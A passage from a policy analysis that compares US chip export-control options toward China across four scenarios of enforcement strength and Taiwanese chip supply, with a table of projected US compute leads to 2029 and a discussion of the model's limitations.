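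Another extension would reveal little, but a lapse would be much more informative because neither Trump nor Xi seems to want one. In The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026), Ryan Hass, who advised President Obama on China, thinks Beijing wants to "prolong this fragile stability for as long as they can". Trump and Xi also planned to meet again at a G20 summit, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026).

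Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) says that the suspension of mineral export controls also covers stricter checks on graphite, which is used in batteries. Beijing could bring back those checks alone as a mild warning.

These dates are of little use for anticipating a crisis over Taiwan, where the warning signs could appear at any time. Chinese coast guard ships might board merchant vessels, insurers might raise their rates for the Taiwan Strait, or tanker operators might refuse to deliver gas. Anyone using these four futures to plan would have to watch for such signs constantly.

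### Comparing the three policies

The same inputs give a rough American lead for each policy. Withdrawing the H200 licences takes another 14 points from China, leaving it with 50 instead of 64 in Rhodium Group's estimate with all three measures. Under a trade, Chinese companies keep all 33 points of rented compute, and enforcement applies only to smuggling. If Taiwan stops, foreign operators cut off every Chinese customer.

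| American lead, end of 2029 | Strict, Taiwan produces | Weak, Taiwan produces | Strict, Taiwan stops | Weak, Taiwan stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten | 11.3 times | 8.5 times | 9.4 times | 9.0 times |
| Hold | 8.8 times | 7.0 times | 7.8 times | 7.6 times |
| Trade away | 6.0 times | 5.8 times | 7.8 times | 7.6 times |

Tightening necessarily gives the largest lead in every future, because compute is the only measure. But its advantage over holding comes entirely from the H200s, and Beijing is already keeping most of those out. Withdrawing the licences might gain Washington almost nothing for now, and could still give Beijing a reason to restrict minerals and close American car factories.

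Stricter enforcement looks like a better investment than withdrawing the licences. Under the hold policy, moving from weak to strict enforcement raises the lead from 7.0 to 8.8 times if Taiwan keeps producing, slightly more than Washington would get by withdrawing the licences with weak enforcement. More inspectors also cost little, and Beijing can hardly call them a new restriction.

Letting China rent chips as part of a trade reduces the US compute lead most in the future where the rule would have worked, from 8.8 to 6.0 times. If chip supply from Taiwan stops, the trade doesn't reduce the lead at the end of 2029, because operators can switch off rented chips. China would still keep any models it had trained on them. This trade is also easier to undo than one that lets China buy Blackwell chips, which would stay in China.

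Keeping the controls as they are and funding better enforcement therefore works tolerably well in all four futures. The US lead never falls below sevenfold, and Washington doesn't give Beijing a new grievance. If Washington has to offer something in a crisis over minerals, rented access to chips through American cloud providers is the least risky concession. Someone who expects decisive AI by 2028 would still prefer to tighten the controls and accept the risk of mineral shortages.

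### What the example leaves out

The example has no probabilities, so a planner can't use it to judge whether to worry more about weak enforcement or about Taiwan. It also treats the two as independent, though strict enforcement could make a blockade slightly more likely by weakening the silicon shield.

All four futures assume that demand for chips stays high. War on the Rocks' *Thinking the Thinkable on an AI Market Correction* (2025) considers what would happen if demand collapsed. Chipmakers with unsold stock would press Washington to let them sell to China, and a recession would make Chinese trade more attractive. Washington would then be tempted to trade away the chip controls for reasons unrelated to the compute lead. Taiwan would lose influence as its chips became less scarce, and Washington might offer Beijing concessions over the island. The article opposes both the sales and the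 concessions, and calls for Congress to set a legal minimum for the controls before any crash.

National totals also don't show how each country uses its chips. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. The example treats a 2024 chip and a 2027 chip as equal if their peak speeds match, and it ignores breakdowns, which would become serious in the second year of a stoppage. It also assumes that the fabs survive. If missiles hit them, the stoppage would last more than two years, and China's own output would matter even more.

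Finally, each row of the policy table assumes that Washington chooses one course and keeps to it for three years. Rhodium Group thinks the United States will most likely not commit to either path, because of fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House.
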